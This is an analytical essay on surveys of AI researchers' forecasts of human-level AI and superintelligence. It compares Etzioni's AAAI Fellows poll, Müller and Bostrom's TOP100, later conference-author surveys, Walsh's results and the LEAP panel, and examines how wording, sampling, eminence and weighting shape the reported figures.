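In an article in the same magazine, Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The figure is right for those who replied, since 60 of the 80 chose a period instead of "never", but the word "inevitable" is wrong. The question asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, and a Fellow who thought it only 60% likely to happen would probably still have named a period. Dafoe and Russell's headline showed how easily someone could use the same results to suggest the opposite, but it was as loose as the one they were mocking.

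The two headlines both rest on correct sums and differ mainly in how the same 54 people are grouped. Etzioni added them to the 20 who said "never" and got 92.5%, while Dafoe and Russell added them to the six who expected superintelligence within 25 years and got 75%.

They also appealed to eminence themselves. They wrote that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all pointed to risks from advanced AI, and that to their knowledge none had claimed superintelligence was imminent. This is good evidence that a person can worry about the risk without expecting superintelligence soon. But they picked these four for having raised the risk, so the list can't show how common the worry was among the Fellows of 2016.

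They also disputed Etzioni's remark that gloomy predictions often ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They answered that engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the value of cheap electricity, and that Bostrom had predicted enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

The magazine printed a response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, beneath their article. He apologised for quoting the Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He listed three points on which he thought both sides agreed: they should avoid personal attacks, they should use data to assess claims about the risk of AI, and the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the second point, he added that his article had offered "unique data on this topic", but his data were about timing, and he did not answer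 the objection that he had never asked about risk. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

### How journalists and Etzioni described the poll

Brown reported the results in *A.I. Experts*, an article for the news site Inverse, on the day they came out. The full headline included the words "Not to Worry, the Singularity Is Still Decades Away". Brown gave all four percentages for superintelligence correctly, but he presented them as forecasts of the singularity, which he linked with the idea that the world would change irreversibly once machines could outthink people. The Fellows had said nothing about such a change or about whether to worry. He also wrote that MIT Technology Review had carried out the survey, which made it sound more independent than it was, because one side of the argument had conducted it.

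Carmichael, writing for the same site, used Etzioni's combined figure of 92.5%. He explained that it covered two answers, but he dated the poll to the summer, although AAAI had sent it out in March.

Etzioni strayed furthest from the poll's wording in an interview with Scientific American. When asked why he thought human-level AI was at least 25 years away, he replied that he had asked the Fellows when there would be a computer system "as smart as people are in the broad sense". He had actually asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, which is far harder to build. A Fellow could easily have expected a machine as capable as an ordinary person in 2035 and superintelligence only in 2060, so the poll doesn't show when the Fellows expected human-level AI.

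He then asked whom readers would trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood". Again he left out the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who fit the first description as well as the Fellows did.

### Converting the TOP100 answers

Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's. A rough check is to work out how a researcher with the median views of the TOP100 would have answered the Fellows poll.

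The 25 years in Etzioni's question ended in March 2041. The TOP100 medians gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between those years, then by 2041 it has covered 17 of the 26 years:

10% + (17 ÷ 26) × 40% ≈ 36%

HLMI would then have to lead to superintelligence before the same deadline. The TOP100 median for this was 50% within 30 years. A machine that appeared between 2016 and 2041 would have at most 25 years left, so the chance can't be higher than 50%:

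36% × 50% ≈ 18%

This is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably much lower. If HLMI arrived in 2039, for example, superintelligence would have only two years to follow, and the TOP100 median for the chance of its following that quickly was 5%. Spreading the chances evenly between the known points, for both HLMI and the step to superintelligence, gives about 8% by 2041. On either figure, the imaginary researcher would have answered "more than 25 years".

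That conclusion does not depend on the assumption of an even rise. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, so the chance by 2041 must be under 50% however it rises, and the chance of superintelligence by then must be under 25%. The difference in definitions strengthens the conclusion, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, whereas Etzioni's version had to be much smarter in practically every field. The TOP100 also assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and without that assumption the chance would be a little lower.

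A hypothetical person who estimates an 8% chance by 2041 leaves a 92% chance for later or never. This is close to Etzioni's 92.5% only by coincidence, because his figure is a share of people rather than a probability. If all 80 Fellows had held exactly those beliefs, none would have chosen a period before 2041, and the result would have been 100%. Each Fellow could also have given bad outcomes the 21% probability that the TOP100 gave on average, and the poll results would not have shown it.

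The same calculation for the other groups shows how little the poll could distinguish. The first and last columns of figures below are calculated from Müller and Bostrom's medians, and the middle column gives their own figures.

| Group | Chance of HLMI by 2041 | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Upper limit for superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 39% | 60% | 23% |
| AGI | 52% | 90% | 46% |
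| EETN | 38% | 55% | 21% |
| TOP100 | 36% | 50% | 18% |
| All | 51% | 75% | 38% |

Every upper limit is below 50%, so even someone with the median views of the AGI group, or with the combined views that Etzioni set out to correct, would have thought that superintelligence would probably take more than 25 years. His result therefore doesn't contradict the figures he was disputing.

These are imaginary people, however, and there may be no real respondent like them. Müller and Bostrom calculated the median for each question separately, and the person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on another. Suppose that three researchers answer as follows:

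| | HLMI by 2041 | Superintelligence by then, if HLMI arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 36% | 10% | 4% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Third researcher | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The medians of the first two columns are 36% and 50%, which multiply to 18%, but nobody in the group believes 18%, and the middle researcher believes 5%. The third would have told Etzioni that superintelligence would arrive within 25 years. If the same numbers were paired differently, the middle figure could be as high as 32%. The calculation shows that typical TOP100 answers are consistent with "more than 25 years", but it can't show how many of the 29 would have chosen that option. Someone could work that out from the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom said they had put online in anonymous form.

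A simpler argument avoids the problem by using only the question about a 50% chance of HLMI. At least half of the TOP100 members who named a year chose 2050 or later. Those members therefore thought HLMI less likely than not by 2041, and superintelligence can't be more likely than HLMI because HLMI has to come first. If the group had answered Etzioni according to what they thought more likely than not, at least half would have chosen "more than 25 years" or "never". The Fellows' 92.5% is consistent with that, as is any figure from 50% to 100%. Dafoe and Russell were right that the two polls don't conflict, although polls this different could hardly have conflicted unless the Fellows had expected superintelligence very soon.

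Bostrom's book also reports the individual answers of Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. The same method puts his chance for 2041 at 32%, so he too would have thought superintelligence more likely than not to take over 25 years. Bostrom considered Nilsson's views quite representative of many experts in the area.

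Walsh was sympathetic to Etzioni's suspicion of the earlier survey but found the two sets of results difficult to compare. He noted that they look similar if one reads Etzioni's question as asking when HLMI would be 90% likely. That reading is reasonable, since a person asked when something "will" happen may give a date by which it seems almost certain. But Walsh thought the question was too ambiguous, and the answer options too coarse, to support many conclusions.

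Even on Walsh's reading, the Fellows appear somewhat more sceptical. A quarter of them answered "never", compared with 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents when asked about a 90% chance. The Fellows were asked about a harder target, which may account for some or all of that gap. A researcher can expect machines to do most human jobs one day and still doubt that they will ever be much smarter than the best human minds at nearly everything.

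## Eminent respondents inside broader surveys

The TOP100 survey and the Fellows poll used different definitions and questions and took place years apart, so comparing them reveals little about how eminence affects forecasts. Comparing junior and eminent researchers within one large survey avoids differences in wording and timing. A gap between the two groups can still come from other differences, such as where people studied or who chose to reply, but analysts can measure and adjust for some of these.

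### The 2016 survey of conference authors

The main example is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which surveyed people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting about two months after AAAI sent out the Fellows poll. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Allan Dafoe, who was on the survey team, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni later that year.

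The team offered a payment and kept the survey to about 12 minutes. The invitation left out the survey's content and goals, so the conference authors decided whether to take part without seeing a cue such as Bostrom's name, which had appeared in both Müller and Bostrom's invitation and Etzioni's question.

The team used the stricter definition of HLMI, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could carry out 90% of professions as well as a typical person, but at twice the cost, would meet the 2013 definition and fail the 2016 one. The team therefore expected previous surveys to give earlier dates, other things being equal.

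Each respondent gave three numbers in answer to either fixed-probability or fixed-year questions. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

### Citations, seniority and region

To see who gave early or late dates, the team looked up respondents' citation counts and seniority, which they measured in years since starting a PhD. They then ran a regression, a calculation that estimates how the forecast varies with each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The quantity they tried to explain was the natural logarithm of the number of years until a respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance. A coefficient of *b* therefore multiplies the forecast by e^*b*. For people with an undergraduate degree from North America, compared with those who had one from Asia, the coefficient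 was 1.05:

e^1.05 ≈ 2.86

If an Asian graduate expected HLMI in 30 years, an otherwise similar North American graduate would typically expect it in about 86. The table shows the same conversion for other characteristics. The 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each coefficient and show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplier | 95% interval |
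|---|---|---|---|
| Log citations, one standard deviation higher | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| Seniority, one standard deviation higher | +0.10 (0.13) | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| Fixed-probability question instead of fixed-year | −0.34 (0.17) | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Degree from Europe instead of Asia | +0.52 (0.22) | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
| Degree from North America instead of Asia | +1.05 (0.21) | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |

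A multiplier of 1 means no difference. The intervals for citations and seniority both include 1, so neither effect is statistically significant, but the effect of region clearly is.

In this study's regression, the citation coefficient is negative, so if anything the more cited researchers gave earlier dates. The estimate is very uncertain. If citations made no difference, chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 45% of the time. The regression therefore does not support the description of this study in a paper on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, as linking lower citation counts to earlier forecasts.

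The regional gap matters for elite samples because their regional mix may differ from that of the rest of the field. About 25% of the 2016 respondents had studied in North America and 30% in Asia. Suppose an elite sample had 50% from North America and 5% from Asia, with everything else the same. Its typical forecast would be about 30% longer (e^(0.25 × 1.05) ≈ 1.30), even if eminence had no effect on opinion. Neither Etzioni nor Müller and Bostrom reported where their respondents had studied, so nobody can adjust their results for this.

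### How large an effect could remain

A result that isn't significant may still leave room for a large effect. How large depends on the size of a standard deviation here, which the team did not report but which we can roughly estimate from their other figures.

Respondents averaged 2,741 citations, but the average of their natural log citations was 5.9, which corresponds to about 365 citations. A few very highly cited people raise the first figure. If log citations follow a bell curve, the two averages imply a standard deviation of about 2 log units, or a sevenfold difference in citations (e² ≈ 7.4). The team's comparison of respondents with non-respondents implies a standard deviation in seniority of roughly nine years.

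Now take a typical respondent with 365 citations who expects HLMI in 40 years. A researcher with 20,000 citations is two standard deviations higher. The best estimate for that person, if they are otherwise similar, is 33 years, but the 95% interval runs from 19 to 55. The survey is therefore compatible with highly cited researchers expecting HLMI in half the time, or in over a third more. (This assumes that the team standardised citations in the usual way, by one standard deviation. Some statisticians use two, which would make the range narrower.)

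The range is even wider for seniority. Someone who began a PhD 35 years ago is about three standard deviations above average, and the best estimate for that person is 53 years, with an interval from 25 to 115. The two effects would nearly cancel out for a researcher who was both very senior and very highly cited, giving a best estimate of about 43 years, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate an interval for the combination.

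These calculations also extrapolate the regression beyond most of its data, a problem known as restricted range. Respondents had started their PhDs an average of 8.6 years earlier. If those times follow an exponential distribution, the most senior quarter begins at about 12 years. Many people at that stage are still seeking their first permanent post, and few could have done the decade of significant work that AAAI usually expects of a Fellow. Grace and colleagues report that 259 people answered the HLMI question in 2016. Under the same assumption, only four or five of them would have started their PhDs at least 35 years earlier.

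The team also compared forecasts across four equal groups ranked by seniority, but these mainly separated doctoral students from people some years past their doctorates, so the comparison could miss a difference that appears only late in a career. Helen Marsh, the imaginary Fellow who worked on automated planning, would probably not have been surveyed, because the team invited only people who had published at a machine learning conference the year before.

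### How much the wording changed the answers

The same survey shows how easily question wording can create what look like differences between groups. The team randomly assigned respondents to the fixed-probability or fixed-year question, so the two groups should have been similar, but those given the fixed-probability question made forecasts about 29% shorter. The interval for that effect only just excludes 1, but later surveys found the effect again.

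Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. The team asked a separate group when full automation of labour would be possible, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is close to the definition of HLMI, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. Yet the combined forecast gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, compared with 45 for HLMI, and a 10% chance within 20 years, compared with 9.

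The gap remained in 2022, when the two forecasts were 2164 and 2060, and in 2023, when they were 2116 and 2047. Grace and colleagues were not sure why, but they suggested several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. When asked about occupations rather than tasks, respondents may have thought of physical work or imagined employers actually adopting the machines. Just before the question about occupations, they had also estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

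The TOP100 median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, 11 years earlier than the conference authors' combined forecast of 2061. The 77-year gap in 2016 is seven times as large. Because the two forecasts used different definitions of HLMI, the 11-year gap can't show that the most cited researchers were more optimistic.

### Walsh's AI and robotics experts

Walsh's results are more directly comparable to the TOP100's, because he used Müller and Bostrom's definition and asked about the same three probabilities. He ran his survey between 20 January and 5 February 2017. Besides the 200 AI conference authors, he recruited 101 robotics experts and, as non-experts, 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. The medians were as follows.

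| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Non-experts | TOP100 (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 | 2024 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 | 2050 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 | 2070 |

The robotics group included some eminent people. Walsh wrote to authors from a leading robotics conference and to Fellows of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, who belonged to its robotics society. He kept sending questionnaires until he had at least 100 replies. He did not report how many came from Fellows or give their answers separately. There could have been ten Fellows or eighty. If there were ten, even extreme answers from all of them would have moved the median only slightly.

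The small difference between the robotics and AI groups does not help either, because the groups worked in different fields and the difference may not come from the Fellows. Walsh also offered respondents fixed dates, with none between 2050 and 2075, and estimated the medians by interpolation. Both medians, 2065 and 2061, fall between those dates, and he found little to distinguish the two groups.

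The AI experts' median for a 50% chance was 11 years later than that of the TOP100, even though the definition was the same. The most cited authors may have expected HLMI sooner than ordinary conference authors did, but the order of Walsh's questions could also explain the gap. His respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk, including the easiest and hardest to automate and some in between, before they answered the question about HLMI. If thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious, as the 2016 results tentatively suggest, it could account for some or all of the 11 years.

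The dates for a 90% chance are even harder to compare. Müller and Bostrom left out people who answered "never", while Walsh's last two options were "after 2100" and "never". His medians of 2109 and 2118 are later than the last date he offered, so they depend on how he treated an open-ended answer.

Walsh's non-experts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2039, more than twenty years earlier than either group of experts did. This fits the view that working in the field changes people's forecasts, but the non-experts had followed a link in an article about an AI victory, so they may have been unusually impressed by AI. Even if working in the field does change forecasts, they need not keep changing as a researcher becomes eminent.

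*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites Walsh's results as support for its own. The team called his HLMI question "almost identical" to theirs and noted that his medians were close to their figure, which they gave there as 2057. But Walsh used the 2013 definition, which the team described elsewhere in the paper as less demanding. His experts gave slightly later dates for an easier target, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the team suggested.

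### Breakdowns in later surveys

A second regression comes from a 2019 survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching this by 2060.

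Their regression covered 289 people and again found no significant effect of citations or experience. In the version with the most variables, the coefficient was +0.08 (standard error 0.11) for log citations and −0.07 (0.09) for years since an undergraduate degree. In 2019, the more cited researchers thus leaned slightly towards later dates and the more senior ones towards earlier dates, the reverse of 2016. Small random errors would produce this kind of reversal.

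Averaging the two surveys, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a clearer picture:

| One standard deviation higher | 2016 multiplier | 2019 multiplier | Combined (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log citations | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.19) |
| Seniority or experience | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.13) |

This calculation is rough because the surveys defined their targets differently, measured experience from different starting points and may have scaled their variables differently. If the surveys are comparable, the researcher with 20,000 citations would be expected to give almost the same forecast as the typical one. The interval around a 40-year forecast would narrow from 19 to 55 years to 29 to 57 years. Eminence could still affect forecasts, but the effect would have to be smaller than the regional gap in the 2016 survey.

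As in 2016, the form of the question mattered more. Zhang and colleagues write that fixed-probability questions made forecasts 57% shorter, but they seem to have read the coefficient of −0.57 as a percentage. Converted properly, it means 43% shorter, still a large effect. They warn that none of their results would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

They also compared 49 people's answers in the 2016 survey with the same people's answers in the later one, which removes the effect of differences between people. The group's forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, and three years is a small part of a career, so this is weak evidence that experience makes researchers more cautious.

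The 2023 survey had many more respondents, but not many more whose eminence was known. Grace and colleagues had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI, but their breakdown by citations covers only 229 of them, in four groups of 53 to 63 people, and their breakdown by time in the field covers 208. Neither characteristic had a significant effect on when people expected HLMI. The published paper gives no coefficients for these comparisons, so this null result can't be combined with the other two. The paper also covers the team's 2022 survey, but the breakdowns by citations and seniority use only the 2023 data.

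Opinions about danger may vary slightly more with experience. In 2023, 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction. Among some of the more eminent groups the shares were:

| Group | Gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
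| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

The share falls steadily with time in the field, to about ten points below the overall figure. Grace and colleagues call the effect of seniority small and do not report group sizes or a significance test. The pattern is worth checking in a larger sample. Even so, almost half of those with at least 20 years in the field and over half of those with at least 10,000 citations saw a chance of 5% or more. Etzioni's headline that the experts did not see a threat would not have described either group in 2023.

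### Eminent researchers answered less often

One weakness of broad surveys is that eminent people are less likely to answer them. The 2016 team compared its respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. The non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations, against 2,741 for respondents, and 11.1 years since starting their PhDs, against 8.6. Both differences are statistically significant.

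The team called these differences small in the main text. That is defensible in one sense, because each is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the non-respondents had answered as the regression predicts, their forecasts would have been almost the same as everyone else's. But they had 65% more citations on average, which is a substantial difference for anyone who wants to know what eminent researchers think. The regression's estimate of how forecasts vary with eminence also comes only from people who replied, so it can't show whether the eminent researchers who didn't reply held different views.

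Eminent researchers were also less likely to respond to the later surveys. In 2019, respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Since the overall response rate was 15%, about one in ten of them replied. Polls aimed at eminent researchers have had higher response rates from them. Müller and Bostrom heard from 29% of the TOP100, and Etzioni heard from 41% of the Fellows.

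## Hand-picked panels and interviews

Some organisers hand-pick eminent people instead of starting from a published list of Fellows or top-cited authors. They invite them to a meeting, collect their public statements or recruit them to a panel.

The loosest example is the 2006 vote at AI@50, a Dartmouth conference, where 41% of the 123 voters (about 50 people) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that machines would need more than 50 years to do so. The voters were clearly sceptical as a group, but the totals do not separate the graduate students from the famous guests, so they do not show how sceptical the famous guests were. If 40 of the voters were students, for example, the share of the other 83 who voted "never" could be anywhere from 12% (10 people, if every student voted "never") to 60% (50 people, if no student did).

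### Lists of prominent names

An even simpler method is to name eminent people who hold a view. In 2015 several writers argued that outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI while the people who built it did not. They mostly quoted the same few researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with a list of 12 researchers who had expressed concern about AI. Ten were still living, including Stuart Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and two AAAI Fellows, David McAllester and Richard Sutton. The other two were Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

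Suppose 1,000 researchers met Alexander's standard of prestige. He could have published the same 12 names whether 2% of them (20 people) or 60% (600 people) had warned of extreme risk. A sceptic could have drawn an equally impressive list from the same 1,000 people. Alexander's list shows that at least 12 people have said these things, but the length of such a list mostly reflects how long the compiler kept looking.

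The people on a list have not answered the same question, either. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and Hans Moravec expected it by 2040, while Sutton spoke only of a significant chance within the lifetimes of his audience. Some of the 12 were not worried. Alexander accepted strong statements about a near-term singularity as well as statements about risk, so he could include Moravec, who welcomed the idea of robots as humanity's heirs.

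The same person can also appear on either side, depending on which statement a compiler quotes. Journalists had presented Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as a voice of restraint, but in a longer radio interview he said he had mixed feelings about the singularity. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify work on even unlikely scenarios. LeCun had called the singularity so remote that one could write science fiction about it. When asked to clarify, he said people should still think about the risk and design precautions, though they had plenty of time.

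One advantage of interviews over questionnaires is that people can answer in their own terms. McAllester recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would come "between five and five hundred years from now". That range covers three of the four options in Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows, so a respondent with McCarthy's view would have had to choose one part of it. But to learn how common such uncertainty is, an interviewer has to ask everyone the same question and report all the answers.

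Alexander worried that his list would suggest a field split into believers and sceptics, when he thought the two sides differed mainly over when to start preparing. For the spread of opinion he turned to Müller and Bostrom's survey, but he used the medians for all four groups. He also wrongly wrote that 75% of researchers "believe" superintelligence will follow human-level AI within thirty years. The 75% was the median probability that respondents gave, not the share who believed it.

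### How LEAP chose its experts

The most systematic attempt to hand-pick a group of experts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. It asks the same people five or six forecasting questions every month and is due to run for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for the first three rounds. For the experts, they wanted the prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult.

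The team began with four groups and drew up a sampling frame for each. For computer science, they used top-cited researchers, stratified by age to include younger people, and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists came from citation lists, conferences and an existing expert panel. Industry staff qualified if they had worked on leading models or worked for well-funded companies, and policy staff qualified if they worked at influential institutions.

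Too few people joined, so the team widened the frames. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Took part | Share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These shares are far below the 41% of Fellows who answered Etzioni and the 29% of the TOP100 who answered Müller and Bostrom. The comparison is a little unfair to LEAP, because Etzioni asked for one answer and LEAP asks for about 40 minutes a month. Still, the panel includes roughly one in twelve of the computer scientists the team wanted.

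Two other recruitment routes relied on other people's choices. The team invited everyone on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 joined. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations. Recommended people had to meet the requirements of one of the other sources or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for students and postgraduate researchers). The screening removed only seven of the recommended people who enrolled, so it did little to prevent panellists from bringing in like-minded colleagues.

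The team then sorted panellists by their current jobs, which raised the number of computer scientists from 61 to 76. Of these, 41 were professors, 23 had written top-rated papers, and ten were among the 200 most cited authors in AI. Their median citation count was 7,100, compared with about 365 for a typical respondent to the 2016 survey of conference authors. Citation counts have grown since then and the two teams may have used different databases, but the gap is nearly twentyfold, so LEAP almost certainly reached more eminent people.

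Prominent people also helped to frame the questions. An academic advisory board and the panellists suggested topics. In the first round, panellists described in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. The team turned the most common answers into a list for the second round and asked what share of the panel would still consider each limitation serious in 2030.

### Adjusting the weights

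About 28% of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of the people on the initial lists. The team defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of those who joined but 18% of the lists.

To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The pollster gives some respondents more weight and others less until the group matches the frame on one characteristic, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous match, so the pollster repeats the cycle until the group matches the frame on every characteristic.

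Here is an invented panel of 100 people with the same percentages of effective altruists and lab staff as LEAP. The first adjustment lowers the share of effective altruists to 14%, and the second raises the share of lab staff to 18%.

| | Unweighted | After first adjustment | After second adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Effective altruist, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
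| Other, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Other, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 |
| All effective altruists | 28 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| All top-lab staff | 8 | 6.8 | 18.0 |

The second adjustment has pushed the effective altruists back up to 15.9%, so the pollster adjusts their weights again. After one more cycle, both totals are within a tenth of a point of their targets. By then each of the four lab employees with no ties to effective altruism counts as about 3.3 people, and each effective altruist outside the labs counts as about 0.4.

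If the effective altruists on this panel gave an event a 40% chance on average and everyone else gave it 20%, the unweighted average would be 25.6%. Reducing the effective altruists' weight to 14% of the total would lower the average to 22.8%. In LEAP's real data, the weights made no meaningful difference to the main results.

Raking works only if the people who joined think like the similar people who did not. If the lab staff with 40 minutes to spare each month were more cautious than their busier colleagues, giving them more weight would make that caution count for more. The team also did not adjust for citations. Top-cited computer scientists on the panel averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among those invited. The team reasonably saw no clear difference in prominence, but if the most eminent researchers were underrepresented and held unusual views, the weights would not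 correct for that.

The LEAP team weights its four groups equally in the overall "expert" figures, so computer scientists account for only 25% of any overall result, and economists and policy staff together account for half. Reporting such a figure as the opinion of leading AI researchers would misdescribe most of the people behind it.

### Paying for accuracy

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, regardless of how accurate their forecasts are. The team also offers prizes for accuracy, which neither Etzioni nor Müller and Bostrom did. Each question has detailed rules for deciding the outcome, so that accuracy can be judged, and most questions include background data.

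For yes-or-no events the team uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect:

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

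Forecasters therefore do best on average by answering honestly. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the best scores can weaken this incentive, because a forecaster who cares only about coming first may do better by gambling on an extreme answer.

The method suits questions that events will settle soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, reports a median expert forecast for the score on a coding benchmark in 2030. A new model matched that score soon after the survey closed. Prizes for accuracy give panellists little incentive on questions about 2100, because they would be paid too late for the winners to enjoy. The team hopes to identify the panellists who do best on near-term questions and see what they expect in the long run, but skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over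 to long-term questions.

### Agreement between groups, disagreement within them

In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four expert groups, which included economists and industry staff. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, and 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. With roughly 70 to 120 people in each group, the comparisons could have missed modest differences, but they would have detected a large and consistent divide between the professions.

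Individual experts disagreed much more, so knowing that someone is an economist does little to predict that person's forecast. When asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter said at least half and the bottom quarter said a tenth or less. On questions where panellists gave a range, the team attributed 51% of the variation to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty.

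Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress where they differed. The public expected less progress. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

LEAP has no comparison group of ordinary AI researchers, so it can't show how eminence affects forecasts. Its four groups gave similar forecasts, which suggests that a specialist's technical knowledge of AI makes little difference once a person is well informed about the subject. The similarity may also mean that prominent people in all four fields read the same reports and talk to one another.

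### The gap from the laboratory leaders

Murphy and colleagues found a much larger difference between their panel and the heads of leading AI companies. They write that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029 and that most of the panel rejects such early dates.

The institute compared the panel's survey responses with public statements it had collected by a list of prominent leaders, whom it did not survey. Not all of the statements fit the summary. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive in five to ten years, possibly nearer five, which means 2030 at the earliest. The leaders also used their own definitions and had investors and recruits among their listeners. Most of them clearly expected faster progress than the panel did, but their quotations don't show precisely how large the gap was.

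The institute misreported its first figures for the panel's views. In the opening round, panellists read three scenarios for 2030. In "slow progress", AI was a capable assistant; in "moderate progress", it was an effective collaborator; and in "rapid progress", it matched or surpassed the best people in most fields. Panellists estimated what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, but the paper's original summary reported these as the probabilities that each scenario would come closest to what happened.

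Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will advance rapidly, in which case 55% of the panel will choose that scenario. Otherwise, she thinks, only 5% will. Her best estimate of the share is:

0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 5% = 25%

A second panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 25% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. He gives the same answer as the first, although he sees no chance that the rapid scenario will win the vote. The average of 23% could therefore have come from people who thought rapid progress fairly likely or from people who thought it very unlikely.

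A co-author of the paper at first defended the presentation. Asking people to predict the panel's verdict allows the institute to score a question that has no objective answer, and the verdict of a large group may be a good guide to the truth. That is a sensible reason to ask the question this way, but it does not make the answers probabilities. By early December the institute had accepted the point and changed the report. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

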